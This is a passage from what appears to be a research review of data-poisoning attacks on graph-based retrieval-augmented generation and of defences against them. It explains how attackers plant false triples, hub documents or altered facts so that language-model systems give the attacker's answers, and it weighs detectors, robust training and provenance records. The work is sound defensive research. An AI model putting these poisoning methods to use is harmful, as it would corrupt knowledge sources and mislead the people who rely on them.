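Zhao and colleagues attack curated graphs by adding triples directly. The attacker uses GPT-4 to generate five plausible wrong answers to a question and matches them to entities already in the graph. A language model trained on the graph then generates sequences of relations that could lead to an answer. The attacker follows each sequence from the entity in the question, stops before the last relation, and uses that relation to attach a wrong answer. If the graph has no suitable path, the attacker creates one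 through a random existing entity. Each wrong answer gets at most four triples, so a question gets at most 20, or about 0.5% of the average subgraph.

One question asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. Before the attack, RoG followed a path from Bachelet to Chile to Spanish. The attacker added triples that listed Portuguese, French, German and Dutch as official languages of Chile, along with other false facts. RoG then answered Italian, German, French and Spanish.

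Chile is probably a hub in Freebase, so this example attaches false facts to a hub. But Zhao and colleagues don't measure degree or centrality, or compare well-connected entities with others. For a system like RoG, an entity's total number of edges may hardly matter. A country can have thousands of edges but only a few official languages, so a system that follows the "official language" relation will find the false ones easily. Truncating a hub's long list of facts therefore gives little protection here.

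The table gives F1 scores in percent with no attack, after adding 20 random false triples at the question's entity, and after the real attack. The last column shows how often the system ranked one of the attacker's answers first.

| System and questions | No attack | Random triples | Attack | Attacker's answer first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoG, WebQSP | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 42.8 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 14.4 |
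| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | 15.0 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 18.9 |
| RoG, ComplexWebQuestions | 54.9 | 49.8 | 36.5 | 43.2 |
| GCR, ComplexWebQuestions | 52.3 | 50.0 | 46.9 | 19.1 |
| SubgraphRAG, ComplexWebQuestions | 49.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 | 29.0 |

Random triples did little harm even though they were directly connected to the question's entity. To do much harm, a false fact has to fit the path that the question calls for, even if it has a prominent position.

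The attack harmed RoG the most, perhaps partly because the attacker used RoG's published model to suggest the relation sequences. The planted triples would then match the paths RoG tends to search for. GCR also uses a graph-trained model, but only to propose paths and candidate answers, and a general-purpose model makes the final choice. Zhao and colleagues think this separation protected GCR.

### Retrieved but not always believed

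RoG and SubgraphRAG retrieved at least one planted triple for more than 90% of the attacked questions, but they repeated the false answers much less often. On ComplexWebQuestions, SubgraphRAG used a planted answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the language model's prior knowledge leads it to reject some false facts. When a planted answer did appear in a system's output, it usually made up a large share of the answers.

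They also gave RoG's retrieved evidence to six language models to see which were easiest to mislead. RoG's own graph-trained model lost the most F1, 32.3 points, compared with 24.0 for GPT-4 and 18.2 for a chat version of Llama 2. They conclude that models better at reasoning over graphs are more sensitive to poisoning.

The evidence for this is weak. The graph-trained model had the highest score both before and after the attack, and a higher starting score leaves room for a larger drop. It lost 45.9% of its original score, barely more than the 44.4% lost by the Llama 2 model, which comes from the same base model but has no graph training. The other four models lost 36.0% to 42.8%. The share of questions with a correct top answer fell by 39% for the graph-trained model and 47% for GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues call the differences in robustness marginal.

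### Planted hubs in a search index

In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) plant documents that they call hubs and satellites, but they attack a graph used as a search index rather than a knowledge graph. Comparing a question with every stored document would take too long in a large plain-retrieval system, so many use an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), in which each node is a document's vector and edges link documents with similar vectors. A search starts at one node, keeps moving to neighbours closer to the question, and stops after exploring a limited number of candidates.

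An edge in this index records only that two documents are similar. It doesn't state a fact, so a system can't chain two edges to answer a multi-hop question. Adding or removing an edge affects which documents a search reaches, but not their contents.

Each satellite document matches one group of likely questions about a topic. The hub documents use terms common to the whole topic, so their vectors should lie close to many satellites. Once a search reaches one planted document, it can move on to others. When 60 planted documents, including four hubs, were placed among two million Wikipedia documents, the system retrieved at least one planted document for 74.0% of questions and gave an answer promoting the attacker's claim for 31.29%. The latter figure was 42.71% when there were only 500,000 other documents.

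Chen, Wang and Zhang tested what the hubs add by replacing them with more satellites. When the search could keep only 16 candidates, the set with hubs reached 68.5% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the set without them. Almost all of this advantage came from the structure of the index, since the two sets did about equally well when the system compared every document. With 256 candidates, the advantage from the index was less than one percentage point.

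Unlike the papers on knowledge graphs, this one measures the degree of the planted nodes in the victim's graph. Only about 45% of the satellites had a direct link to a hub. When Chen, Wang and Zhang searched for documents with unusually many incoming links, using a threshold that flagged about 1% of clean documents, they found none of the planted ones. The planted hubs therefore did not have a very high degree. They helped the attack because they linked planted documents to each other, and a defence that looks only for well-connected nodes would miss them.

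## Detecting poisoned structure when a question is asked

Filters that judge the wording of single passages caught few of the poisoned texts described so far. A detector that reads the graph has more evidence, because it can compare each fact with the facts around it. A true hub with one altered fact is still difficult for any such detector. In the graph of H and K, for example, an attacker could change "a has lived in H" to "a has lived in K". Every entity would still be real, and seven of the eight edges would still be true.

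### Signs of tampering in a graph

If a graph records that m is the sister of s and also that s is a parent of m, at least one of those facts is false. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) checks for such contradictions without hand-written rules. It takes random walks through the graph and counts how often each relation directly links the two ends of each type of path. A fact is suspicious if other facts connect its two entities by a type of path that almost never occurs with the fact's relation.

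The check detected 83% to 100% of the contradictions that Jwa and colleagues added to the retrieved facts. When they instead replaced part of a true fact in the graph before retrieval, it detected at most 2% of the changes, because an altered fact usually has nothing to contradict it. In the short lists of evidence selected for two sets of Freebase questions, only 2.5% of the facts between named entities had a second path connecting the same entities. On one of the sets, WebQSP, replacing a needed fact led to an undetected wrong answer for 43% of questions.

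Retrieving more facts creates more paths to compare, but the check still missed nearly all planted contradictions. At least one fact had a second path in 93% of SubgraphRAG's 100-fact lists, yet the check flagged only 1.2% of the lists with a planted contradiction, the same share as before the planting. In the short lists, its overall false-alarm rate was about 1%, but it flagged 27% of the consistent lists that had a second path.

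Jwa and colleagues also flag a second value for any relation that nearly always has only one, such as place of birth. With this rule, the check caught 64% of the second values they added to the WebQSP graphs. An attacker who adds a false birthplace is therefore more likely to be caught than one who replaces the true one. Neither rule would catch the change to a's city, because people can live in several cities and the graph has no second path between a and K. The false date of death in Stan Lee's entry would probably have passed too, since the entry had no earlier date of death to conflict with it.

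Unusual links between communities are another possible sign. In the KEPo attack, Chen and colleagues linked planted texts to one another to try to form one large community. A detector could look for a group of new nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. But legitimate links between communities can also be rare, and removing one as suspicious would help the attacker.

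A defender who keeps old copies of the graph could also look for sudden changes in a node's neighbourhood. GragPoison gives a new entity six edges in graphs where the average was at most 1.5, which should stand out. But moving a from H to K only lowers H's degree from 5 to 4, and the same edit to DBpedia's largest hub would remove one of its roughly 470,000 edges. No published defence seems to have tested this comparison against attacks on graph-based retrieval.

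In *SERAG*, Moncla, Salazar and colleagues (2026) compare facts with their neighbourhoods, but only in a single snapshot. Their detector scores how well the words of a fact fit together and how well the relation fits the neighbourhoods of its two entities, then combines the two scores. They tested it on political events from the news, mixed with implausible events written by GPT-4.1. When fakes made up 10% of the test facts, the detector found 45% of them, and 31% of its alarms were correct. On events later than its training data, these figures fell to 39% and 26%.

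Hubs may be especially hard for this kind of detector. It averages a node's incoming neighbours separately for each relation, so one false neighbour among 1,000 contributes only a thousandth of the average. Checking entity types wouldn't help either. *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that mismatched types often reveal extraction errors, but K and H are both cities. LogicPoison swaps names only within a type, so its changes would also pass.

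### Checking a question one hop at a time

HoG-GRAG, a defence that Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues presented at ACL 2026, looks for inconsistencies step by step. According to the review of defences in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, HoG-GRAG splits a multi-hop question into an ordered series of smaller ones and checks each hop for signs of poisoning. It then removes the entities and relations it flags as compromised.

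GragPoison's Stuxnet example shows why the order could matter. Asking first what technique the malware uses can expose both the true technique and the planted one before either leads to a detection method.

The system still has to decide which of the two conflicting facts to remove. Liang and colleagues present the planted fact as a recent replacement for the true one, so a rule that trusts the newer fact would remove the true one. Credibility labels could help if the system has a reliable way to assign them.

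An attack that rewrites the true fact leaves no such disagreement. After the attacker moves a to K, a question about who else has lived in a's city gives K at the first step and x, e and f at the second. Each step has a clear answer, and nothing in the graph contradicts it. According to the thesis, none of the graph defences it reviews, including HoG-GRAG, compares the graph's values with an authoritative outside table. That comparison would catch the change directly if the table covered a's place of residence.

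The thesis also criticises defence research for usually testing against an attacker who doesn't adapt. It cites a filter that suppressed planted text until the attacker edited about 1% of the characters, which restored most of the attack's success. An attacker who knew how HoG-GRAG works could try to plant facts that agree with one another across hops. GragPoison's supporting entities already do some of this by providing a false answer to the second step.

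### Training the model on damaged graphs

Another option is to prepare the language model for a damaged graph. Fei, Fei and colleagues, in *DMI-RAG*, a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, retrain the model so that it still answers correctly when some of the retrieved facts are wrong. They distinguish semantic corruption, where a relation has the wrong meaning, from structural corruption, where added or deleted edges disrupt a chain of facts. Their training objective has a term for each:

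$$J(\theta) = I_{\text{sem}}(A; G \mid Q) + \lambda\, I_{\text{struct}}(G; G^{+} \mid Q).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $A$ the answer, $G$ the retrieved graph, $Q$ the question and $G^{+}$ a harmlessly altered copy of the graph. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Neither term is easy to compute, so the training maximises lower bounds on them.

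The first term trains the model to prefer responses based on clean graphs to responses based on corrupted ones. The second trains it to represent a graph and its harmless variant similarly, and a maliciously altered graph differently. Two helper models produce the harmless and malicious variants, and the malicious ones get harder as the main model improves. Training takes three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 A100 graphics processors.

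Fei and colleagues altered 10%, 20% or 30% of the edges in a graph from Wikidata, split equally among additions, deletions and changed relations. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA at the 30% level. The last column shows the share of its clean score that each method lost. All the methods use the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Clean graph | Damaged graph | Share lost |
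| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2 | 19.5 | 49.0% |
| RobustRAG | 41.7 | 28.9 | 30.7% |
| ATM | 43.1 | 30.2 | 29.9% |
| DMI-RAG | 46.2 | 39.8 | 13.9% |

ATM, the strongest competitor, also trains the model against an attacker but treats the retrieved graph as plain text. With 10% of edges altered, DMI-RAG lost 4.2% of its clean score and ATM lost 12.3%. With 20% altered, they lost 8.9% and 21.4%. DMI-RAG's method did not reduce accuracy on clean graphs, where it also scored highest, but it made answering 38% slower. DMI-RAG led ATM by 9.6 points on damaged graphs, and about a third of that lead was already present on clean graphs.

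Leaving out the semantic training lowered the score by 4.0 points, and leaving out the structural training lowered it by 2.2. Removing the gradual increase in difficulty lowered it the most, by 8.3 points.

These budgets are far larger than one altered fact at a hub. Changing 10% of Wikidata's graph would take an enormous number of edits, and the poster doesn't compare damage at hubs with damage elsewhere. A model trained this way would probably accept that a lived in K, because the relation makes sense and the chain is complete. It might still reject the claim if it had already learned something about a.

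Fei and colleagues tested three attackers with full knowledge of the defence. They report a detection rate of 100% against one and a rate at least as high as for random damage against another. But the poster doesn't explain how a model trained to answer questions flags an attack, or how often it flags clean graphs. The poster also doesn't report answer accuracy for these three tests, so they provide little evidence of how many wrong answers such an attacker could cause.

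### Weak connections among retrieved documents

*TopoGuard* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) studies an attack that plants documents that are harmless individually but misleading together. In one example, one document says that Boeing has facilities in Seattle and another says that Seattle is a centre of drug trafficking. A language model might then associate Boeing with drugs. In a small test with 50 questions and ready-made sets of documents, Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's false answer 17 times.

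TopoGuard builds a new graph for every question. Its nodes are sentences from the retrieved documents, and its edges connect sentences with similar meanings, weighted by their similarity. Let $W$ be the table of edge weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix containing each sentence's total weight. The normalised Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second-smallest, $\lambda_2$, is also 0 if the graph is in separate pieces, and it is small if only weak edges hold two parts together. The detector's score is $1 - \min(\lambda_2, 1)$, and it flags the question if the score is above a threshold.

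Suppose the system retrieves two documents of two sentences each. Sentences in the same document have a similarity of 0.6, and sentences in different documents have a similarity of $w$, which is lower. Each sentence then has a total weight of $0.6 + 2w$. Giving one document's sentences the value $+1$ and the other's $-1$ produces the eigenvector for $\lambda_2$, so

$$\lambda_2 = 1 - \frac{0.6 - 2w}{0.6 + 2w} = \frac{4w}{0.6 + 2w}.$$

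If the documents are moderately related, with $w = 0.2$, $\lambda_2$ is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. If they have little in common, with $w = 0.05$, $\lambda_2$ falls to 0.29 and the score rises to 0.71.

For the main tests, Dahal and Xiong replaced one of the two documents needed for each question with a document on a related topic but dissimilar in meaning. The table shows the percentage of these replacements that each method caught when its threshold allowed about 1% false alarms.

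| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\lambda_2$ | 26.6 | 5.7 |
| $\lambda_2$ and shared names | 32.6 | 5.6 |
| Community structure | 35.1 | 7.3 |
| Average similarity, no graph | 20.1 | 2.4 |
| LlamaGuard-2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Dahal and Xiong emphasise that their recommended version, which also counts the names that documents share, caught 21 times as many attacks as LlamaGuard-2. But LlamaGuard-2 filters unsafe content, so it is unlikely to flag two ordinary documents that don't belong together. Average similarity is a fairer comparison, and it caught 20.1% of attacks on HotpotQA without any graph.

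The $\lambda_2$ detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of clean HotpotQA questions and 1.0% of clean MuSiQue questions. The rate rose to 3.4% for the quarter of clean MuSiQue questions whose documents had least in common. Those documents were even less similar to each other than the documents in the MuSiQue attacks, so the detector can't easily distinguish such questions from attacks. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, the HotpotQA rates would produce about 15 false alarms for every attack caught, so refusing to answer every flagged question would mostly block clean ones.

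TopoGuard has the most informative tests against an attacker who knows the defence. When the attacker searched for extra documents to connect the two unrelated ones, the $\lambda_2$ detector still caught 22.2%. Inserting documents that imitated a chain of reasoning backfired, raising the share caught to 36.8%, and padding the evidence with random sentences raised it to 42.7%. Some of the increase from padding may come from the longer text. A threshold set for six sentences flagged more than 5% of clean questions when Dahal and Xiong used it on ten sentences.

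The fourth strategy evaded every version. The attacker chose the replacement from the 256 documents most similar to the genuine one, and the $\lambda_2$ detector caught 1.3% of these attacks, barely above its false-alarm rate. Most poisoning attacks on knowledge graphs probably resemble this strategy, since their planted text is about the same entities as the true text. TopoGuard also failed against PoisonedRAG. With one poisoned sentence among six, it ranked attacked questions as more suspicious than clean ones only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

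These results don't carry over directly to attacks on hubs, because TopoGuard's graph connects retrieved documents, not the entities they describe. Whether H has 5 edges in the knowledge graph or 5,000, TopoGuard processes only the few retrieved sentences that mention it. Changing a's city alters one word in one of those sentences, which would barely affect the similarities.

Applying the same measure to the knowledge graph wouldn't help much either. With all edge weights equal to 1, $\lambda_2$ for the graph of H and K changes as follows:

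| Change | $\lambda_2$ |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.144 |
| Swap the names H and K | 0.144 |
| Move a from H to K (false) | 0.134 |
| Add a new resident of K (true) | 0.120 |

A legitimate update changes the value more than the false edit does, so a threshold sensitive enough to catch the edit would also flag the update.

### Guarantees for personalised PageRank

Instead of trying to recognise an attack, a defender can calculate whether any attack of a given size could succeed. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, do this for models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. Each node $u$ has a score $h_c(u)$ for each class $c$. The model classifies a target node by running personalised PageRank from it and averaging these scores, using the walk's weights $r(u)$. The margin between the predicted class $y$ and another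 class $c$ is

$$m = \sum_u r(u)\,\big(h_y(u) - h_c(u)\big).$$

The defender divides possible edges into fixed ones, which the attacker can't change, and fragile ones, which the attacker can add or delete. A local budget limits the number of changes to each node's outgoing edges, and a global budget limits the total. If the predicted class's smallest margin over every other class is positive across all permitted graphs, no permitted attack can change the prediction. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method, because it covers every attack within both budgets.

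With only local budgets, an algorithm can find the smallest margin exactly, even when the number of permitted graphs is enormous. It starts from any set of changes, calculates how much each possible change would help the attacker, and keeps the most helpful ones at each node, repeating these steps until the set stops changing. With a global budget the exact problem becomes intractable, so Bojchevski and Günnemann calculate a lower bound on the margin. The guarantee holds if the bound is positive, but a negative bound doesn't prove that an attack exists.

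In tests on citation networks, more predictions were safe when the attacker could only delete edges than when the attacker could also add them. Making the walk restart more often also increased the number of safe predictions and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%. The increase agrees with the earlier limit on how far an edit can move the PageRank weights. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the method to cases where adding and deleting edges are not equally hard for the attacker. This would suit retrieval, where publishing a new page is usually easier than removing someone else's.

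Nobody seems to have applied these certificates to graph-based retrieval, and Fei and colleagues list certified limits as future work. The mathematics should largely transfer, because HippoRAG scores a passage by adding up PageRank weights, so the difference between two passages' scores has the same form as the margin above. If the smallest margin were positive, a needed passage would be guaranteed to stay ahead of a competitor.

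The graph of H and K is small enough to do this by hand. In the earlier question of how a is connected to e, x ranked last of the five nodes the system kept. Suppose the two edges at x are fixed and the attacker can delete any one of the other six. K passes equal weight to x and f, and H passes equal weight to x, b, c and d. Since x receives weight from both cities, it stays ahead of the other four, so it remains in the top five whichever edge the attacker deletes. If the edge between x and K is fragile, the guarantee fails, as the earlier deletion showed.

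Like the earlier limit, the certificate assumes fixed restart points, so using it with HippoRAG 2 would need more work. It also covers only what the system retrieves, not whether it is true. If an attacker swapped the names H and K, x would still be in the top five, but the answer would name the cities in the wrong order. A certificate with a budget of one deletion and one addition might guarantee that the system still finds x after the attacker moves a to K, but the system would also retrieve the false claim that a has lived in K.

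RobustRAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), certifies the answer itself for plain retrieval. The language model responds to each retrieved passage, or small group of passages, separately, and the system combines the responses so that a few poisoned passages can't determine the result. This is harder for multi-hop questions, because the model may need two passages together to find the answer. RobustRAG would also be difficult to use with Microsoft's GraphRAG, because once a false statement is merged into a hub's description, the system can't isolate it as a separate passage.

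## Protecting central nodes and keeping alternative paths

A defender can also act before any question arrives, while people edit the graph or the system builds it. Operators and researchers have tried most of the measures below, but rarely against an attack on graph-based retrieval.

| Measure | Where it has a track record |
| --- | --- |
| Stricter editing rights for important entities | Wikidata, against vandalism |
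| Less weight for hubs | Graph-based retrieval, to improve accuracy |
| Rewiring to add robustness | Simulated attacks on a power grid and the Internet |
| Falling back from the graph to the source text | Graph-based retrieval, under random deletion |
| A source record for every fact | Graph-based retrieval, to trace errors |
| Arbitration between conflicting facts before storage | Graph construction and the memories of AI agents, on honest data |
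| Protection chosen by centrality | Only proposed for graph-based retrieval |

### Stricter review for important entities

Wikidata has good reason to protect its most used entries. A request on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers and editors track software problems, describes how thousands of Russian Wikipedia articles once showed "mainkra" in place of "Russia". Editors reversed the change within an hour, but updates were slow, so many readers saw it. In a case described in Phabricator's *protection level propagation*, someone changed the label of Iraq to "Iran". The false label soon spread to Wikipedia but the correction didn't, so many biographies kept a nonsensical cause of death.

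These edits affect a curated graph in the same way that LogicPoison affects a text collection, but a Wikidata vandal has to change only one label, while LogicPoison has to replace every mention of a name.

Wikidata's editors agreed to semi-protect every entry that 500 or more Wikimedia pages use, which blocks edits from unregistered users and new accounts. According to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, one program is meant to list the unprotected entries above the threshold and another to protect them. Editors would lift the protection if use later fell. The list is not public, presumably because it would show vandals which important entries are still unprotected. The policy dates from 2019, and a later count found 48,097 entries with indefinite semi-protection, though this rule may not account for all of them.

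The threshold is based on how much an entity is used rather than on its degree. A retrieval system could apply a similar rule by logging which entities appear in the evidence for users' questions. But an entity that suddenly becomes important would stay unprotected until the next count, and the Wikimedia Phabricator specification for the list leaves the time between counts undecided.

The rule is aimed at casual vandals. In the discussion of the Iraq case, one editor cites figures from 2015 showing that 63% of bad edits by unregistered users changed labels, descriptions or alternative names, and only 5% changed statements, which hold facts such as a date of death. A determined attacker could register an account and wait. Semi-protection also stops honest newcomers from linking new articles to an entry, so some editors want to protect labels and statements separately from those links.

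### Which two nodes to review

If reviewers of the graph of H and K have time to watch two entries, ranking by degree selects the two cities. Ranking by betweenness selects H and x, the person who connects the two cities. Which facts each choice protects depends on where the graph stores them. Wikidata stores a statement in the entry of its head entity, so "x has lived in K" is stored in x's entry, and editing that statement does not change K's entry.

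| Entries under review | Facts covered if reviewers see only edits to those entries | Facts covered if reviewers see every fact that mentions them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H and K (highest degree) | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| H and x (highest betweenness) | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

If reviewers see only the entries they watch, watching the cities protects the cities' names but none of the residences. An attacker could then delete the fact that x lived in K, which would split the graph in two. Watching x protects both facts that connect the halves, but an attacker could still change K's name.

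If reviewers see every fact that mentions a protected entity, ranking by degree works better, because every edge in this graph ends at a city. But reviewers would then have to check every edit in the graph. In DBpedia, protecting just the largest hub this way would cover 3.7% of all edges. Neither ranking would stop an attacker from inventing a new city, J, and claiming that a had lived there, since the claim mentions no protected entity.

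A graph built from text has no entry to lock, so reviewers would have to check incoming passages that mention a protected name. For names as common as countries and years, those passages could make up most of the collection.

Ranking nodes one by one may not find the best set to protect. In *Suppressing epidemics with a limited amount of immunization units*, Schneider, Mihaljev and colleagues (2011) chose whom to immunise by directly minimising the number of people who could still catch the disease. This worked better than immunising the nodes or links with the highest betweenness. For a retrieval system, the equivalent would be to choose the protected set that leaves the fewest questions open to attack.

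### Limiting a hub's influence

Several retrieval systems already give less weight to common entities, as HippoRAG does by counting the passages each entity appears in. A2RAG, the system by Liu and colleagues that uses personalised PageRank only as a last resort, divides each starting entity's weight by its degree. If a question names both H and K, H gets 37.5% of the restarts and K gets 62.5%. An attacker who planted five more residents in H would lower its share to 23%. Liu and colleagues tested no attacks, and they didn't test A2RAG without this rule, so the rule's effect on accuracy is unknown.

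A stricter option is to cap the number of facts the system retrieves about any one entity. Suppose it keeps three facts about H, chosen at random. Each of H's five true facts then has a 60% chance of being kept. Connecting a to e requires two of them, that a lived in H and that x lived in H, and both are kept only 30% of the time. The cap doesn't favour true facts over false ones. If an attacker adds a sixth resident, the false fact makes up one-sixth of the evidence about H on average, with or without the cap.

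A cap on the degree used for ranking could help the attacker. In the earlier example of GragPoison, the false claim that a lived in J needed at least 40 supporting entities if H had 40 residents. If the system counted no degree above 5, four supporting entities would be enough for a tie. The cap would stop a planted entity from winning by degree alone, but it would also remove the advantage of a well-documented true entity.

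### Building in alternative routes

Engineers protect physical networks by making sure that no single failure cuts them apart. Schneider, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks*, looked for the cheapest way to do this. They measured robustness as

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{Q=1}^{N} s(Q),$$

where $s(Q)$ is the share of the original $N$ nodes still in the largest connected piece after an attacker has removed $Q$ nodes. The attacker always removes the node with the most remaining edges. Unlike the threshold at which a network falls apart, $R$ also reflects the damage done before that point.

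Their method picks two edges at random and exchanges their endpoints, which leaves every node's degree unchanged, and keeps the change only if $R$ rises. In the two real networks, they also required that the total length of the connections not increase. Changing about 5% of the links raised $R$ by 45% for the European power grid and 55% for a map of Internet service providers. The point of collapse hardly moved, so the gain came from keeping larger pieces connected during the attack.

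In simulations, the most robust networks resembled an onion, with the hubs in a core and rings of less connected nodes around it. Two nodes of equal degree nearly always had a path between them that avoided nodes of higher degree.

The method doesn't work for a knowledge graph, because the edges are claims about the world. Swapping the endpoints of the edges from H to a and from K to e would preserve every node's degree, but would also record that a lived in K and e lived in H. To add redundancy without inventing facts, a defender has to find more true ones, for example by running extraction again or adding sources.

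If d really had lived in K as well, all 8 remaining nodes would stay connected after x is deleted, whereas now the largest piece has 5. But $R$ would rise only from 0.136 to 0.148, because the simulated attacker deletes H and K first. A defender worried about bridges would therefore need a measure other than $R$.

The second route also protects less if both routes rely on the same source. If one directory lists the residences of both x and d, an attacker who edits that directory can cut both routes. An alternative route doesn't help with a question about a single fact, such as where a has lived. That fact needs a second, independent source.

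### Falling back on the source text

The original documents can serve as a backup when the graph is damaged. When A2RAG resorts to personalised PageRank, its last stage, it retrieves the source passages for the highest-scoring nodes. With an intact graph, 13% of HotpotQA questions and 15% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions reached this stage.

Liu and colleagues deleted random nodes and their edges but left the text unchanged. The table shows the percentage of needed evidence found in the top five results, on 200 questions from each set.

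| System | HotpotQA, intact | HotpotQA, 40% deleted | 2WikiMultiHopQA, intact | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 40% deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2RAG | 73.6 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 55.4 |
| LightRAG | 67.5 | 44.5 | 63.8 | 41.0 |
| Text only | 59.0 | 58.0 | 54.2 | 53.4 |

A2RAG lost about a fifth of its score and LightRAG about a third. By the end, A2RAG was only about two points ahead of the system that used no graph. The fallback seems to keep the score roughly at the level of plain retrieval without preserving the benefit of the graph.

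The comparison with LightRAG is puzzling. Liu and colleagues call it a graph-only baseline, but its scores on the intact graph match those of its "mix" mode, which also retrieves text directly. If LightRAG still had access to the text, it should not have fallen so far below the text-only system.

Random deletion also doesn't model a targeted attack. In the earlier graph of 1,000 entities, deleting the ten hubs removed about 20 times as many facts as deleting ten random nodes. Deleting a hub would also remove the link to its passages, and the last stage of A2RAG depends on that link.

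Against a targeted attack, this kind of fallback would mostly help when evidence is missing. If an attacker deletes the edge between x and K, A2RAG might detect that it can't connect a to e and find the passage about x. If the attacker instead changes a's city from H to K, A2RAG finds a complete answer next to a and doesn't search the text. A2RAG checks its final answer against the retrieved evidence, but here that evidence is false. Poisoning the source text would also corrupt the fallback, which relies on that text.

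### Recording where each fact came from

In El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, every extracted fact keeps a link to the exact text it came from. The system answers with a formal database query and records which facts the answer used and how it combined them. The record is a polynomial, in which multiplication joins facts that the answer needs together and addition separates alternatives. Let $p_{aH}$ stand for the stored fact that a has lived in H, and so on. If both x and d have lived in both cities, the connection between a and e has the record

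$$p_{aH}\,p_{eK}\,\big(p_{xH}\,p_{xK} + p_{dH}\,p_{dK}\big).$$

A defender who distrusts one fact can set it to zero. Removing $p_{xK}$ leaves the route through d, but removing $p_{aH}$ makes the whole expression zero, so that fact is a single point of failure even though a has only one edge. This check would show more directly than any centrality score which facts a particular answer depends on. El Amrani and Galárraga applied their system to 400 benchmark questions and found extraction and query errors even behind some correct answers, but their demonstration does not cover attacks.

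Merged descriptions are harder to trace to their source documents. LightRAG's descriptions of entities and relations don't record which documents they came from, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*. When a filter in that study withheld the text of an unregistered document, the document's wording still reached the model through these descriptions in 14 of 16 cases. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes provenance checks modelled on software supply-chain security, but they are designed for plain retrieval, which has no merged descriptions.

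Park and colleagues, whose attack alters the finished index, propose tracing each summary to its sources, checking it against the underlying nodes when a question arrives, and building summaries to limit the influence of outliers. They tested none of these defenses. They also argue that tampering with a summary is practically impossible to verify, because a summary of many sources has no single correct version. This makes it hard to judge whether a summary is true, but detecting a later change is easier. A system could compute a digital fingerprint of each summary, edge and score during indexing and check that it still matches before use. This should catch their attack unless the attacker can also replace the fingerprints, but it wouldn't detect text that was false before indexing.

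### Settling conflicts before storage

A system can also compare a new fact with the stored ones and reject it, or replace the old one. *WorldDB* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, extracts candidate facts, matches their entities to existing ones, and flags contradictions, in that order, before writing to the store. *Quipu* (2026), a store for knowledge graphs, rejects writes that violate a policy but keeps a record of them, so a defender could look for repeated attempts on the same entity.

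All of this requires a definition of conflict. *TOKI* (2026), also about agent memory, defines two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and relation, different objects, and overlapping periods of validity. This definition has some awkward results on the graph of H and K.

| Facts about one person | Contradiction under the definition? | Reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x lived in H; x lived in K (no dates) | Yes | Both true |
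| a lived in H until 2020; a has lived in K since 2021 | No | The second is false, and a never left H |
| a lived in K (the fact about H has gone) | No | False |

In the first row, a rule that keeps only one value would delete half of the bridge between the cities. *MemGraphRAG* lists this as a separate kind of conflict, in which facts from different periods seem to contradict each other because the graph has no dates. The second row is GragPoison's cover story, which claims that the true fact stopped being true on a certain date. The third can go unnoticed if the system rebuilds its graph from edited text, but a system that kept the old fact could catch it.

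The system then has to choose between the conflicting facts. The thesis on construction regulations describes a 2026 protocol, *Write-Time Conflict Governance*, that chooses by timestamp and confidence before a relation enters the graph. GragPoison and KEPo exploit a preference for recent facts. *MoM* (2026), another memory system, resolves conflicts by order of arrival, which would favour an attacker who writes last. But it keeps the replaced values, so a defender who discovers the attack can restore them.

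*HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) instead gathers the passages behind conflicting facts and has a language model merge, revise, keep or remove the facts, so a planted passage would count as support for its own claim. *PURPOSE* (2026) studies poisoning aimed at retrieval systems that resolve conflicts. LedgerRAG, which the thesis also describes, weighs source authority as well as dates and conflicts, but it does so while answering a question, not when facts enter the graph.

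Overly strict cleaning can harm retrieval even without an attacker. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that merging near-duplicate facts at storage time lowered recall below that of plain retrieval, because the merged facts lacked details that later questions needed. The final version of the method keeps distinct facts and replaces a fact only when a newer one contradicts it.

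A system could use centrality to decide which changes need stricter checks. It might accept most new facts from one source but require two independent sources for a change to a heavily used entity or to a fact that many answers depend on.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested whether protecting central nodes makes graph-based retrieval safer than protecting other nodes. An experiment could use one text collection and one set of questions, and let the defender protect a fixed amount of text from changes by the attacker. The limit should be on text rather than nodes, because a hub appears in far more passages than an ordinary entity.

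The defender would choose passages in several ways: at random, by the degree of their entities, by betweenness, and by how often they supplied evidence for an earlier sample of questions. The final test would use different questions, so that the last method couldn't select passages using the test questions.

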